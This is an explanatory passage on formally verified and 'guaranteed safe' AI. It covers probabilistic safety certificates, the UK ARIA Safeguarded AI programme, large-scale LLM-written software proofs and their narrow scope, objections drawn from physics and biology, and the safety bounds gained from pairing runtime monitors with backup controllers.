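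If the modeller knows only a range for a probability, the program can assume the worst value in that range. Suppose the modeller knows only that the slow robot's chance of skidding is at most 0.2 percent a minute. The worst case is then a 1.2 percent chance of a crash, so the proof fails even if the robot is safe enough.

Most real systems have too many states to list. One alternative is a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check. For the fast robot, suppose driving has a score of 0, skidding 0.1 and crashed 1. A driving robot's expected score a minute later is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. A skidding robot's is 0.1 × 1, the same as its present score, and a crashed robot's score never changes. So the average score rises by at most 0.001 a minute, to at most 0.06 after an hour. Since a crash scores 1 and no state scores less than 0, the chance of a crash is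 at most 6 percent. This bound is slightly looser than the exact answer, but anyone can check it without calculating the probabilities for each of the 60 minutes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such guarantees to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their definition, a verifier combines a world model with a safety specification to produce a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. "World model" here covers any description of the environment, including one written by hand. The model can be incomplete, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible effects.

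"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the specification and the verifier separately. The lowest grade of world model is no explicit model. Above it come learned simulators, then causal models that experts have audited, then models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of what people want, and verifiers range from no check, through testing, to formal proof. A high grade for one part can't make up for a low grade for another. For example, a flawless proof about an unreliable simulator shows little about the real world.

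Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate guarantees for AI in physical settings as well as in software. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams would work on mathematical methods for such guarantees.

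The programme has since cancelled an £18 million phase for training specialised AI because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). It also dropped a planned second round of physical applications, although the existing projects will continue to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

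Ammann's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the new plan and gives two reasons for the change. AI has advanced faster than the programme expected, and governments now seem less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. Neither reason implies that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But the programme ends in 2027, so most of its evidence will probably come from software.

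### Proofs about software

Software suits formal proof because people designed its rules. A processor's specification defines what each instruction does, and a program's initial state can be known exactly. Until recently, the obstacle was the labour that proofs required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of CompCert, a compiler for the language C, at about 3 person-years. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

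Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that run a library on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzz tests can't try every input, since there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of ten bytes alone. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a statement about all inputs up to a set size. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and the proof checker Rocq checked it.

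The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith (2026) gives the length in the title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts Claude's Rocq code at a billion lines. Both figures are far above seL4's, though a longer proof isn't necessarily harder.

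The theorems have a narrow scope:

| What they cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library | other ways of using the libraries |
| every input under 64 MB | larger inputs |
| crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks written into the code) | wrong results that no assertion catches |
| one thread, with a fixed amount of memory | several threads running at once |
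| a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor | other processors, and any error in the model |

An image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could satisfy such a theorem. Claude also patched some of the libraries before proving them safe, so those proofs don't cover the unpatched versions that people may still be running. It found no proof for some targets.

Other work is removing some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the complete behaviour of a Linux process on 64-bit x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. The proof is about the finished machine code, so it does not rely on trusting the compiler.

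A proof doesn't rule out errors in the parts of a system it doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break a compression program verified in the proof language Lean. In 105 million runs, Claude and a set of testing tools found no memory errors in the application's own code. They found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs didn't cover, including the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. This is good evidence for the proofs, but it also shows why a claim that a program is "verified" should list exactly what the proofs cover.

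When proofs are easy to produce, the other two parts become relatively more important. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a developer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software kit for building agents and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but don't think it answers whether the code is correct. If a language model writes the program, the model of the program and the specification, it can make the same mistake in all three, and the proof will still pass. Somebody has to check the specification against what people wanted, which involves the difficulties described earlier.

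### Objections from the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that there is nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for the physics, chemistry and biology that a robot or a medical AI must deal with. Even with such rules, he expected it to be very hard to measure the initial state well enough to prove strong guarantees.

The second problem is more serious when errors grow. If an error in a measured position doubles every second, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 1 metre after 10 seconds and 1 kilometre after 20. Each further 10 seconds of accurate prediction requires a measurement about 1,000 times as precise. In a system that corrects itself, such as a thermostat, errors shrink, so a rough measurement can support a guarantee that covers a long period.

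Biology is a hard case because we also lack its rules. Proving that a machine for making DNA never produces anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence does in a living body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it replaces making AI itself safe.

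"Harmful" also has no formal definition. A specification can forbid a collision, which is a condition on positions, but nobody has a formula that covers injury, deception and the loss of a livelihood. Ammann proposes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This provides a baseline, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful. Doing nothing can be a poor baseline, as with the driver on a winding road in the discussion of side effects. Ammann treats part of the problem as political and wants the people affected to deliberate over which risks are acceptable.

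### Cautious models and narrow tasks

Steve Omohundro, who defends the approach, agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments in his reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* but drew different conclusions. He expects AI to become much better at mathematics over the next decade, and people to need protection from much more powerful adversaries.

Cautious models can make up for some missing knowledge. The proof about the slow robot needs no theory of friction, only a reliable upper limit on how often it skids. If the chance of a skid is at most 0.1 percent in every minute, regardless of what has happened before, the guarantee holds whatever causes the skids. The drawback, as with a shield, is that a limit loose enough to be safe may rule out useful actions or make a proof impossible. The modeller must also know which variables matter, since someone who has never heard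 of a disease can't put an upper limit on its spread.

Narrow tasks need fewer variables and a simpler specification. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls it a toy example. He would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as countries ban the sale of drugs that lack them. But the bounds for drugs come from trials on people, so the comparison supports requiring measured risks more than requiring proofs.

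In a physical system, one can also prove properties of the software alone. Ammann cites a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered only the software's behaviour, not the weather or the pilot. A comparable proof for an AI agent could show that the software around it never lets it open certain files, even though nobody can prove what the agent will try to do.

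### When the model is wrong

Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to 0.1 percent per run when the model is accurate, and the model is wrong in 2 percent of runs. The proof gives no protection in those runs, so the only safe assumption is that they all fail:

P(failure) ≤ 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098,

or about 2.1 percent. A perfect proof, with no failures at all when the model holds, would lower the bound only to 2 percent. Halving the frequency of model errors would lower it to about 1.1 percent, so better models are worth far more here than stronger proofs.

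A monitor can reduce the damage. Ammann's thesis describes a monitor that checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the model, and systems that combine it with a main controller and a backup controller. Suppose the monitor detects 90 percent of the runs in which the model is wrong, early enough to act, and the backup then prevents failure in 95 percent of them. The bound becomes the sum of three parts:

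| Kind of run | Share of runs | Chance of failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model holds | 98% | at most 0.1% | 0.098% |
| Model wrong, monitor detects it | 1.8% | at most 5% | 0.090% |
| Model wrong, monitor misses it | 0.2% | up to 100% | 0.200% |
| All runs | 100% | | 0.388% |

This calculation assumes that false alarms do no harm. It also requires a backup that doesn't depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, braking hard is useless as a backup if the monitor has detected ice.

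The figure of 2 percent has to come from observation, because the proof takes the model as given. If the model holds in all of 149 independent test runs, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it is wrong in at most 2 percent of runs. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes 2,995 such runs. Both conclusions apply only if the agent later works in conditions like those of the tests, and an attacker looking for the model's mistakes will try to create different conditions.
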